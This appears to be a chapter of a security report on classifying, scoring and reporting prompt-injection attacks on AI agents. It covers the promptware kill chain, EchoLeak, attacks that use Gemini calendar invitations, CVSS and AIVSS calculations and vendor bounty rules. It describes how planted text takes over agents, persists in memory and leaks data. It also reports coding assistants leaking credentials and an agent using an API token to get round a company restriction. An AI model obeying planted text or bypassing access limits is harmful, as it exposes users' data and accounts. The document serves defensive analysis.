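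GCVE's record for the programming tool Eclipse Theia also lists two weaknesses. An attacker could prepare a code repository with files that replaced the assistant's system instructions when someone opened the repository. The record therefore combines CWE-1427 with CWE-829, which covers functionality taken from an untrusted source. It also lists two possible effects, data theft through an image and arbitrary command execution. A single tag for the cause and another for the effect would have left out one weakness and one effect.

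*Prompt Injection*, a page that maps the term across catalogues, gives its NIST identifier as NISTAML.018 in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2. The corresponding part of the 2023 edition was a numbered section on direct prompt injection, so anyone filing an indirect case should check the 2025 text before using that identifier. The label "NIST" alone is also ambiguous. Reddy and Gujral's table for EchoLeak cites NIST SP 800-53, which catalogues security controls such as least privilege, not attacks.

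OWASP's 2026 list includes mappings to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list. People can use these to find related entries, but not to fill in a record automatically, because a risk can come from several weaknesses, each of which can have several effects.

### The promptware kill chain

Catalogue tags don't show the order of events. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed describing these attacks as a kill chain, a sequence of stages that an attacker works through and a defender can interrupt. They call the planted input "promptware" and consider it a new class of malware. They define it as any input, such as text, an image or sound, that someone gives to a language-model application to trigger malicious activity with the application's own permissions.

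The first version of the paper had five stages. The revised version, from February, has seven, because it adds reconnaissance and separates command and control from persistence.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the context window | A user asks Gemini about a day with a hostile invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past the model's refusals or the product's restrictions | The text tells Gemini to wait for the user's next reply |
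| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to find out which data and tools are available | A 2024 demonstration chose its next step this way |
| Persistence | The text survives in a document store or in memory | A web page plants an entry in ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | That entry sends ChatGPT to a GitHub page for its orders |
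| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or people | An email assistant copies the text into outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the goal | Data theft, a payment, an open window |

Attacks can skip stages. An attacker who already knows the product can plan every step in advance without reconnaissance. Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. Only two of the 36 cases in the paper achieved command and control through prompts alone. In some others, the planted text got the agent to run ordinary malware, which then handled command and control.

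The argument for calling these attacks malware is that their sequences resemble traditional malware campaigns. The last stage determines the type, so an attack that steals files is an infostealer and one that streams a camera is spyware, both of which security teams already know how to respond to. Treating the attack as a chain also draws attention to the later stages, where a defender can still limit the damage after hostile text has got in. The researchers' review found only three classes of defence that address lateral movement, three that address command and control and none that address reconnaissance. In an essay for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues call the usual discussion of these attacks "dangerously myopic" because it concentrates on the injection.

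The paper gives conflicting counts of attacks with four or more stages, with 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. Its breakdown by period lists seven in 2024 and 15 from 2025 to January 2026, and the total of 22 matches a count of the individual cases. The introduction's 15 is probably the figure for the later period alone. Nine of the 22 attacks reached five stages and none went further, so the full seven-stage chain describes a possible attack that hasn't yet appeared in any case.

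### Objections to the kill chain

Kodem agrees that injection is only the way in, but objects to treating jailbreaking as privilege escalation. In a working system, tool permissions, policy checks on calls, the sandbox and any human approval limit what an agent can do. Kodem was reviewing the five-stage version, but the revised paper still has this problem. Its EchoLeak entry lists, under privilege escalation, that Copilot automatically mixed retrieved text from different sources. Copilot normally worked this way, and the attacker didn't have to overcome a refusal.

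Kodem also asks whether two analysts would classify the same case the same way, since the paper gives no decision rules. The entries for persistence suggest that they might not. The paper counts an attack as persistent if the text waits in a store that the application searches. EchoLeak qualifies because its email stayed in the mailbox. Two attacks on other products started from a GitHub issue, yet only one has an entry for persistence. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the definition alone doesn't explain it. If waiting in a store didn't count, five of the 22 attacks would drop to three stages, leaving 17 with more than three.

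Kodem points out how these attacks differ from ordinary malware: there is no executable file, the text may or may not come up again, and its spread depends on people's workflows. Someone who thinks of them as malware may expect to find the harmful file, delete it and be finished. Deleting the EchoLeak email would have removed that copy of the text, but the next email could have used the same weaknesses. Brodt and colleagues could reply that ordinary malware also exploits flaws that remain after the clean-up. That is true, but the record still needs a separate field for the flaw.

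Some of Kodem's criticisms no longer apply in full. Kodem complained that the first version left out reconnaissance, and the revision adds a stage with that name. But Kodem meant the work an attacker does beforehand, such as choosing which document store to target, while the new stage happens inside the application after the injected text arrives. Kodem also wanted the evidence graded, but the revised table still lists research papers, company blog posts and a real transfer of $47,000 in cryptocurrency without grades.

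Stage names don't carry over between kill-chain models either. NVIDIA's kill chain for AI systems has a "poison" stage that covers direct injection, indirect injection, tampering with training data and altered images. Anyone who reports a stage should say whose model it comes from. A kill chain is useful for asking how far an attack could have gone, but the stage count depends too much on the analyst to serve as a classification by itself.

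### Three cases on the same form

The first two columns below use published attacks. The third uses an invented example in which a wiki page gives the wrong bank account number for a supplier and contains no instructions.

| Field | EchoLeak | Gemini and the boiler | False account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who planted the text | An outside sender | Someone whose invitation reached the calendar | Someone able to add text to the wiki |
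| Carrier | Email | Event title | Wiki page |
| Retrieval route | Copilot's search after an employee's question | A request for upcoming events | A search for the supplier's details |
| Weakness | The model obeyed the email, a filter missed a link format, and a Teams address passed on the request | The main model obeyed an event title, and an unrelated reply let the action go ahead | Nobody checked the number or who had written it |
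| Permission used | The employee's access to company data | Control of the user's home devices | The employee's access to the wiki |
| Effect on data | Private text could reach the attacker's server | None needed | A false answer, with nothing exposed |
| Outside action | Only the web request that carried the data | The boiler came on | None by the assistant |
| Persistence | The email stayed in the mailbox | The event stayed in the calendar | The page stayed in the wiki |

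For EchoLeak, the natural tags are AML.T0051 for the technique and CWE-1427 and CWE-1426 for the weaknesses. From OWASP's 2026 list, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling all apply. Reddy and Gujral also tag the Teams relay as server-side request forgery, an old web flaw in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. That tag helps the people who maintain Teams, because they could fix the relay without knowing anything about language models.

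The boiler case shares AML.T0051 and CWE-1427 with EchoLeak, but its effect is different, so it gets ASI01, ASI02 and excessive agency (LLM03:2026), and no disclosure tag. Each scenario needs a separate record. Brodt and colleagues put the home-device and Zoom surveillance attacks from the same study in one row. However, the boiler attack passed from one Gemini agent to another, while the Zoom attack also moved to a different app and exposed video of the user. Fixing the way Gemini opened apps would have stopped only the Zoom attack.

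The false account number fits RAG poisoning (AML.T0070) but not prompt injection (AML.T0051). CWE-1427 doesn't fit either, because the model didn't treat data as an instruction. The effect is misinformation (LLM07:2026). A team that filed this case under prompt injection might install a detector for planted instructions, which would miss the false account number because it contains no instruction.

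If the employee then pays the wrong account, the record should list the payment as a consequence and note that a person made it. Zenity Labs describes a similar attack in which Copilot gave the wrong bank details and cited a reputable file as its source. If the planted text had specified which file the assistant should cite, that would be an instruction, and AML.T0051 would belong in the record as well.

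The form also helps when people disagree about the label. SearchLeak put a prompt in a web address, and Copilot's software treated the prompt as the employee's own request. Analysts might disagree about whether that is prompt injection, but they could all record a link as the carrier, the employee's click as the way the text reached the model, and the software's treatment of the address as a weakness.

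### Cases with no planted text

An agent can leak data or bypass a restriction even when nobody has injected anything. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* (November 2026) reports two such cases that the security company NordLayer found with its own monitoring product.

In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file containing a GitLab access token. The same file held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project without the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read when they run) and exposed more passwords.

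"Data leak" describes this result fairly well, but "prompt injection" would be wrong on the facts reported, because the instruction to use the file came from the project and the engineer's request was genuine. The record lists "none reported" for who planted the text. The weaknesses are that one file held unrelated secrets and that the assistant could read all of them when it needed one. Moving the other passwords to a separate vault would help here, but training the model to distrust outsiders' text would not. The effect on data is disclosure to the AI service, and TechRadar doesn't report any misuse of the credentials.

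In the other case, an employee wanted information from Confluence, a program for company documents, but the assistant's official connection appeared to block it. The employee asked whether creating an API token, a credential that programs use, would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The employee suggested this route, although TechRadar describes the agent as bypassing company restrictions. The useful entries are the employee as the person who asked, a restriction that covered only one connection, and the token as the permission used. Classifying the case as an attack by the agent would obscure the gap in the restriction, which the company can fix.

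Both accounts come from a vendor with an interest in selling monitoring, and neither company is named. They are still useful for classification because all three cases involve an assistant and internal data, but the details of these two would lead to different entries from EchoLeak's.

Malicious software can also control an agent without any planted text. In the July 2026 attack on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension forged the user's click. The record should list the extension as the entry route and the browser's failure to distinguish a forged click from a real one as a weakness. If the case were tagged as injection, investigators would search emails and web pages that had nothing to do with the attack.

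### When nobody can tell what caused it

Suppose a user who has given an assistant access to their calendar finds that tomorrow's interview has been deleted. The assistant may have followed an instruction in a stranger's invitation or misunderstood a request to clear the afternoon, or another person with access to the calendar may have removed the event. The outside action is certain, but its cause isn't, so the correct entry is "cause not established". Recording "prompt injection" because it is the best-known explanation would lead later readers to count a guess as a finding.

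To establish injection, an investigator needs the planted text, evidence that it was in the context window before the action, and some reason to think the action depended on it. Finding a hostile email in the mailbox meets only the first condition, because the assistant may never have retrieved it. A log of the full context would show whether the second is met. To test the third, the investigator can repeat the request with and without the suspect text, much as Rahman and Kim compared each planted page with a clean one. Each version needs several runs because a model may behave differently on the same input. The product may also have changed since the event.

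The assistant's own explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce a fluent account of something that didn't happen. In the coding case, the assistant's output included "I leaked secrets" and sensible advice to replace the credentials. Investigators can use such a statement to decide which logs to check, then record what they find there.

Sometimes the logs no longer exist, or the attacker's page has changed since the agent read it. The investigator can still complete the other fields. If a record shows the deleted event, the calendar permission the agent used and the time of the tool call, someone can restore the event and restrict the delete tool before the cause is known. If the invitation that caused the deletion turns up a month later, the investigator can change only the entry for the cause and note the date and the evidence for the change.

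## Rating severity

Someone has to decide how urgent a case is even when its cause is still unclear. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, but the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5.

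### How EchoLeak got 9.3

GCVE (2025) reproduces the judgements behind Microsoft's score. CVSS writes these judgements as a string of eight short codes, and in version 3.1 each code except the one for scope has a fixed weight.

| Entry | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | The attacker can work over a network | 0.85 |
| AC:L | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:N | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
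| UI:N | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| S:C | The damage reaches beyond the flawed component (scope changed) | Selects the formula |
| C:H | Serious loss of confidentiality | 0.56 |
| I:L | Limited loss of integrity | 0.22 |
| A:N | No loss of availability | 0 |

The last three weights combine into a base figure for the damage:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

The formula for changed scope turns this into the impact, and the first four weights give the exploitability, which measures how easy the attack is:

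Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.72

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08, which gives about 9.29. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 9.3. The designers of CVSS chose the constants only to make the scores roughly match experts' rankings of real flaws.

### Whether a routine question counts as interaction

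The term "zero-click" corresponds to the entry UI:N, meaning no user interaction. EchoLeak does nothing until the employee asks Copilot a question, so Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) goes too far in describing it as working "without any user interaction". Changing the entry to UI:R, meaning that a user has to do something, lowers the weight from 0.85 to 0.62 and the exploitability to about 2.84. The score is then 8.2, which makes EchoLeak High instead of Critical.

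The wording of CVSS 3.1 favours UI:R for EchoLeak, since UI:R covers any action a user must take before the attack can succeed. The case for UI:N is that the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone. An employee who uses Copilot will eventually ask it something, whereas most people who receive a phishing link never click it, so scoring both attacks as UI:R would understate EchoLeak's severity.

CVSS 4.0 has a middle setting, "passive", for limited interaction that the user doesn't realise is helping an attacker. That setting fits EchoLeak better than either older option. But *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the 4.0 score as still pending. The entry was last changed in August 2025.

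The employee's question affects the damage from an attack more than the chance of one. The EchoLeak research showed that the question largely determines which documents are in the context window for the attacker to take. CVSS counts the question only under ease of attack, and the rating of high confidentiality impact (C:H) assumes that the employee asks about something sensitive.

### Two official scores for one flaw

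Microsoft and the NVD agree on UI:N and disagree about scope and integrity. The NVD treats the damage as staying within the flawed component (S:U) and finds no loss of integrity (I:N). Changing UI:N to UI:R in each version gives four defensible scores:

| Judgements on scope and integrity | No interaction | Interaction required |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's (changed, low) | 9.3, Critical | 8.2, High |
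| The NVD's (unchanged, none) | 7.5, High | 6.5, Medium |

Neither organisation's entry gives reasons. The NVD has the better case on integrity, because EchoLeak copied data without changing it, although Microsoft could argue that the attacker altered Copilot's answer. Scope is harder to settle. Microsoft's reading is supported by the fact that Copilot drew on a mailbox and company files with their own access rules, but all of these belong to one Microsoft service. The score is Critical only with Microsoft's readings of interaction, scope and integrity together, and changing any one lowers it to between 8.2 and 8.6.

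Other databases copy one score or the other. INCIBE lists 9.3, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5, so two companies that both fix Critical flaws first could prioritize EchoLeak differently. The discrepancy made no practical difference here because customers had nothing to install.

The same record also includes ratings from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which answers three questions about a flaw instead of calculating a score. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. According to the record history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA first entered the impact as partial on 11 June 2025 and changed it to total three days later.

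The other rating is EPSS, an estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EchoLeak's EPSS score on 16 November 2026 was 7.2%, higher than the scores of about 94% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May 2025, so that score is not a sound basis for setting priorities.

### What the number leaves out

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which has only two values, Low and High. Changing it to High would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5, and an injection that works 60% of the time would get the same High rating as one that works 2% of the time. This is tolerable for most software flaws, because an exploit that works once usually works again under the same conditions. But a model may follow a planted instruction on one run and not on the next.

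The damage also depends on what each user has let the agent do. The calendar invitations used to attack Gemini are an example, scored here with UI:R. If a user has connected only a calendar, the worst outcome might be a deleted event, which scores 4.3 as a limited loss of integrity within the calendar. If the user has connected the windows of a flat, the outcome could be a serious loss of integrity in another system, which scores 7.4. The invitation and the flaw are nearly the same in both cases. CVSS lets a company recalculate a score for its own systems, but employees of the same company may have granted different permissions.

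CVSS gives little weight to harm to people outside the system. When ChatGPT Atlas sent a phishing message to a user's WhatsApp contacts, a CVSS score could reflect the misuse of the user's account, but not the money a contact might lose by trusting the message. Version 4.0 scores effects on other systems separately and has optional entries for physical safety, but it has no entry for a contact's financial loss.

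A security report can fill these gaps by stating, alongside the score, the success rate and number of attempts, the permissions on the test account, and who else could be harmed. It should also give the full CVSS string, the version and the scorer's name, because a bare "9.3" or "7.5" doesn't show the judgements behind the difference.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents that starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. OWASP explains why with the example of an ordinary database flaw. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an autonomous agent could use it to read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

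The assessor rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include its autonomy, the power of its tools, its memory between sessions, its contact with other agents and how unpredictable it is. The formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F / 10 × T) × M

F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

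One of OWASP's examples concerns RAG poisoning. A disgruntled employee with high privileges corrupts the document store behind a company's public relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8. The agent scores 1 on six features, 0.5 on three and 0 on one, so F is 7.5. The agent's features add (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06 points, and the final score is 8.9.

OWASP's full mark of 1 for self-modification is doubtful. OWASP defines that rating as the ability to alter tools or control flow, or to write and run code, but the agent in the example only retrieves documents. With 0 for self-modification, the score would be 8.4, which is still High.

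AIVSS covers some of what CVSS misses. Its ratings for tools and autonomy reflect an agent's permissions, and its starting score, which comes from CVSS 4.0, includes effects on other systems. It also rates unpredictability, but a more erratic agent scores higher regardless of whether an attack on it works 2% or 90% of the time.

The scores also bunch together. In the first eight of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 become AIVSS scores between 8.9 and 10.0, and seven of the eight are Critical. Those examples assume weak safeguards, which is the default. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, so no agent that has them can score above 6.7, and even the worst flaw is Medium. A flaw's AIVSS score can also fall below its CVSS score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value awaiting evidence from real use. It also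 warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the steps between them aren't equal, but the formula adds up ten ratings and so treats the steps between those ratings as equal.

OWASP's advice for flaws that score low on CVSS and high on AIVSS is more useful than the score itself. OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or shortening its memory, because patching the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

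There is little sign that many people use AIVSS. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 was due in 2026. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Ecosyste.ms' *www-project-artificial-intelligence-vulnerability-scoring-system* listed 52 stars and 27 copies made by other users for the project's public code repository. That is a small following, though companies could use the formula without touching the repository. EchoLeak's record has no AIVSS score, and nobody can calculate one from its CVSS score of 9.3 because OWASP rules out CVSS 3.1 scores as a starting point.

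### How the invitation study rated its own attacks

*Invitation Is All You Need* uses a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. It rates harm to a person instead of harm to a system. Each attack gets an impact rating from negligible to critical on each of four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and the overall impact is the highest of the four. The likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, that describe how easy the attack is. A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

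For example, the researchers rate the financial impact of opening a flat's windows as negligible and the operational impact as minor. They rate the safety impact as severe because a burglar could get in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the resident through the open window. The overall impact is therefore critical.

| Likelihood factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
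| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs roughly a computing degree |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation time | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The user makes a common request |

The scores add up to 15, and their average of 2.5 is just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". A critical impact combined with that likelihood gives a Critical risk. Someone who didn't accept the point about photographs would use the safety rating instead and get Very High.

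The method is better than CVSS 3.1 at scoring how much user interaction an attack needs. An attack scores 3 if it needs no interaction (zero-click), 2 if it needs a frequent request, such as asking about today's meetings, and 1 if it needs an unusual request. Scoring the attack as fully zero-click would raise its average to 2.67 but would not change its rating.

The label "very likely" is misleading, though, because all six factors describe how easily someone could attempt the attack. They don't cover how often Gemini follows the instructions in the invitation, or whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. The study also reports no success rates.

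The researchers say that 73% of the threats they analysed carry a High to Critical risk, but their own list has ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. Counting the Zoom attack twice, once for the calendar and once for email, would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. Leaving out the three scenarios they didn't run themselves would also give 73%, or eight out of 11. The discrepancy is small, but the same people designed the attacks, chose which ones to include and scored them, for a paper meant to challenge the belief that such attacks pose little risk. Including more minor attacks would have lowered the percentage without making anyone safer.

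They also estimated the risk with a set of defences in place, and every threat fell to Medium or below. They assumed an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, expert skills, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The average likelihood is 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely", so one extra point on any factor would return the most serious threats to High. Yair later used a trick in the conversation to get round Google's actual defences. These weren't the same set, but the result makes the assumption about what an attacker would need look optimistic.

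### Microsoft's two levels

Vendors have their own rules for deciding which reports are serious. In its published severity table for AI flaws, Microsoft rates prompt injection Critical if an attacker can, without any user interaction, steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user. The rating drops one level, to Important, if the attack needs one or more clicks. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the flaw as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

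Under these rules, EchoLeak is Critical if asking Copilot a question doesn't count as interaction, while SearchLeak would be Important because it needed a click. SearchLeak could reach more data, but the table doesn't account for that. Stealing merger papers and deleting a lunch appointment get the same rating if neither needs a click. However, Microsoft says it uses the table as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is.

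The content category can understate the harm from poisoned facts. If a planted wiki page makes Copilot give an employee the wrong account number for a supplier, the attacker has only influenced the output, yet the company may lose the payment. Microsoft reserves the right to classify cases that the table doesn't cover, and this would be a good case for using it.

Microsoft's labels don't always match CVSS bands either. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) covers another Copilot leak, CVE-2025-53774, which Microsoft labels Critical. The page gives a CVSS score of 7.5 (High), while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) gives 6.5 (Medium). STAR Labs appears to have mixed two assessments. Its 7.5 matches a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, but its breakdown lists both losses as low, which produces INCIBE's 6.5. Anyone who reports a flaw as "Critical" should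 therefore name the scale.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the programme excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but covered attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data. Many attacks on Gemini use prompt injection to do one or the other.

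Separating the technique from its effect resolves the contradiction. In Google's announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct only "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback button inside each product. They explain that the button records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose and retrain the model. An injected prompt that makes Gemini say something rude is therefore a content report, while one that makes Gemini act on someone's account can earn a reward. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's qualifying examples, an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

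Google had made much the same distinction earlier. According to a scope table in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, from December 2023, Google accepts reports of injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets. It also accepts reports of injections into tools whose output is used in decisions that directly affect users. But TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google managers admitting that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

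| Category | What it covers | Highest basic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaking private data without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Context manipulation | Lasting changes to a victim's AI environment, without significant user interaction | $5,000 |

The first two amounts come from SecurityWeek. The third comes from Particle's *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, which adds that bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000. The condition about user interaction comes from Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. The top amounts are for Google's main products, such as Search and the Gemini apps.

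Google thus offers more for an unauthorised action than for a leak, whereas CVSS gives confidentiality and integrity equal weight. The low maximum reward for context manipulation is harder to justify, because a false memory may do nothing for a week and then cause repeated leaks. A researcher who finds one would therefore benefit from demonstrating a later leak too. Rewards also depend on what a company wants researchers to look for, so they are at best a rough guide to severity.

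### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 to cover harmful flaws that may not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. A third-party prompt injection qualifies if the attacker's text can reliably take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive data, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Neither Microsoft's table nor Google's announcement sets a minimum success rate. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the bounty, although it runs occasional private programmes for some of them. Like Microsoft and Google, it separates harmful actions and leaks from content that is merely unwelcome.

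There are good practical reasons for a threshold. Dziemian and colleagues found that some successful attacks failed when replayed on the same model, and a company can't investigate an attack it never sees happen. The company also has to check that its fixes work. If an attack worked half the time before a fix, five failures in a row afterwards are decent evidence that the fix works, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if it had no effect. If the attack worked 2% of the time, it would take about 170 failures in a row to get equally good evidence.

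An attacker doesn't need that reliability. If an email works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, seven emails give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Seven odd messages might alert the recipient or trigger a spam filter, but the attacker can also send one message each to thousands of people. If 10,000 agents read an email that works 1% of the time, about 100 of them follow its instructions. *Invitation Is All You Need* describes the effort of scaling up its attacks as negligible, since the attacker only has to send the invitation to more people.

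The threshold applies to a particular attack, not to the average over all attempted attacks, so a researcher who finds a wording that works 20% of the time can keep revising it until it passes 50%. This takes work that a criminal could skip, and it delays the report while the weakness stays open.

OpenAI's announcement gives no required number of runs for measuring an attack's success rate. With only a few runs, two researchers could report the same attack and get different decisions by chance. In a ten-run test, an attack that works 40% of the time would meet the 50% threshold in about 37% of tests, and one that works exactly half the time would miss it in about 38%.

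A 50% threshold is reasonable for sorting reports but far too high for measuring danger. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices should worry about an attack that works 5% of the time. OpenAI could keep the threshold for harm that users can easily undo and accept a lower rate for payments, deleted backups and leaked passwords. It would have to run more tests to confirm those reports, but that seems worthwhile to learn about the attacks before an attacker does.

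## Deciding whether a case is a vulnerability or an incident, and who must be told

A severity score describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, whether or not anyone has done it. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, while an incident is an event that affected a system or its data. EchoLeak is a vulnerability with no known incident. A job interview that disappears from a calendar is an incident, even if nobody finds the weakness that allowed it. A company that confuses the two may report a researcher's demonstration to a regulator, or treat a real theft as just a bug for the vendor to fix.

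### Seven claims and the evidence for each

A headline about an agent "hacked by hidden text" could refer to anything from a suspicious sentence on a web page to an emptied bank account. Each claim in that range needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Planted text found | A copy of the email, event or page, with its author and the time it arrived |
| Text retrieved | The search log and the full text that the software gave the model |
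| Model obeyed | The model's output, and repeat runs with and without the planted text |
| Action attempted | The tool call with all its details, or the link or image in the answer |
| Action completed | The tool's reply, and the history kept by the calendar, mail system or bank |
| Data received | The attacker's server log or inbox, a relay's log of outgoing requests, or a record of who opened a shared object |
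| Harm confirmed | A bank statement, a login with a stolen password, or an account from the person affected |

A case can reach a higher rung without meeting the lower ones. An injection that deletes a calendar event does harm without anyone receiving data, and an assistant that only answers a question can cost a company money by giving a false account number. There may also be evidence for a higher rung but not for a lower one, as when a calendar's history confirms a deletion that nobody can explain.

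Each claim also needs the name of the account it concerns. A researcher with a test account can demonstrate every stage up to received data without causing an incident. But if a customer's agent follows instructions in a hostile email and a policy blocks the tool call, an attack has reached a real user and stopped at an attempted action. That case should be recorded even though nothing was lost, because the next attacker may choose an action that the policy allows.

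### What nobody can reconstruct without the logs

If a company keeps only the conversation the user saw, it loses the retrieved text and the tool calls. Repeating the user's question later won't reliably retrieve the same text, because the store has changed and the agent may word its search differently.

The source can change too. In *Comment and Control*-style attacks on coding agents, which planted instructions in the titles of proposed code changes, the attacker could afterwards change the title back to something like "fix typo", close the proposal and delete the agent's message containing the stolen keys (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). A website can also show hostile text only to AI agents, so an investigator who opens the same page in a browser won't see it. Without a copy of the text as the model received it, nobody can prove that the software retrieved it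 or compare runs with and without it.

Without a record of the tool calls, an investigator can't distinguish an action that a safeguard blocked from one that the model never tried. The calendar or mail service may still have its own history, but if the agent uses the user's login, that history may not show whether the user or the agent acted. The details of each call also matter, including the full address of any page the agent opened.

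Keeping full logs is a privacy risk because a log of every context window is a second copy of the user's private mail. A company could keep full logs for a month, let only a few investigators read them, and afterwards keep only the document identifiers, the times and a hash of each text. An investigator can use the hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, to check whether a recovered email is the one the model read, but can't use it to recover a lost email.

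### EchoLeak as a demonstration

In the title of their case study, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. The attack worked on a real product, from the email to the outgoing data. But they report no evidence that anyone used it against a customer, and they credit private disclosure with preventing harm.

A more accurate status would be "vulnerability confirmed and fixed, theft demonstrated by researchers, no known exploitation". The word "known" matters because the flaw was open for at least four months and someone other than Aim Labs could have found it. The final request to the attacker came from a Microsoft server, so the strength of Microsoft's assurance depends on how long it kept the relevant logs and how thoroughly it searched them.

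### Planted text on the public web

Planted instructions are easiest to count on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then rejected more than half as harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million searched.

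The paper's headline figure of 15,300 instances includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched them for pages that already contained the phrases, so the larger total can't show how common the phrases are on the web. It gives a better picture of what people want the text to achieve. One instance can have several objectives.

| Apparent objective | Instances |
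|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Website operators had placed about 81% of the prompt-injection text found in Common Crawl on their own sites. Much of it seems aimed at companies that scrape websites. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's results but bring the author no other benefit. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the system's hidden instructions and only four targeted secrets.

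Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the instances were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page. Others were in comments in the page's code or in text the same color as the background. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

The researchers tested 100 of the planted prompts on 13 models. For each prompt, every model had to summarise four versions of the page, which made 5,200 runs. By the paper's counts, the models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models whose developers don't publish their size did so in 0.6% of runs. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text.

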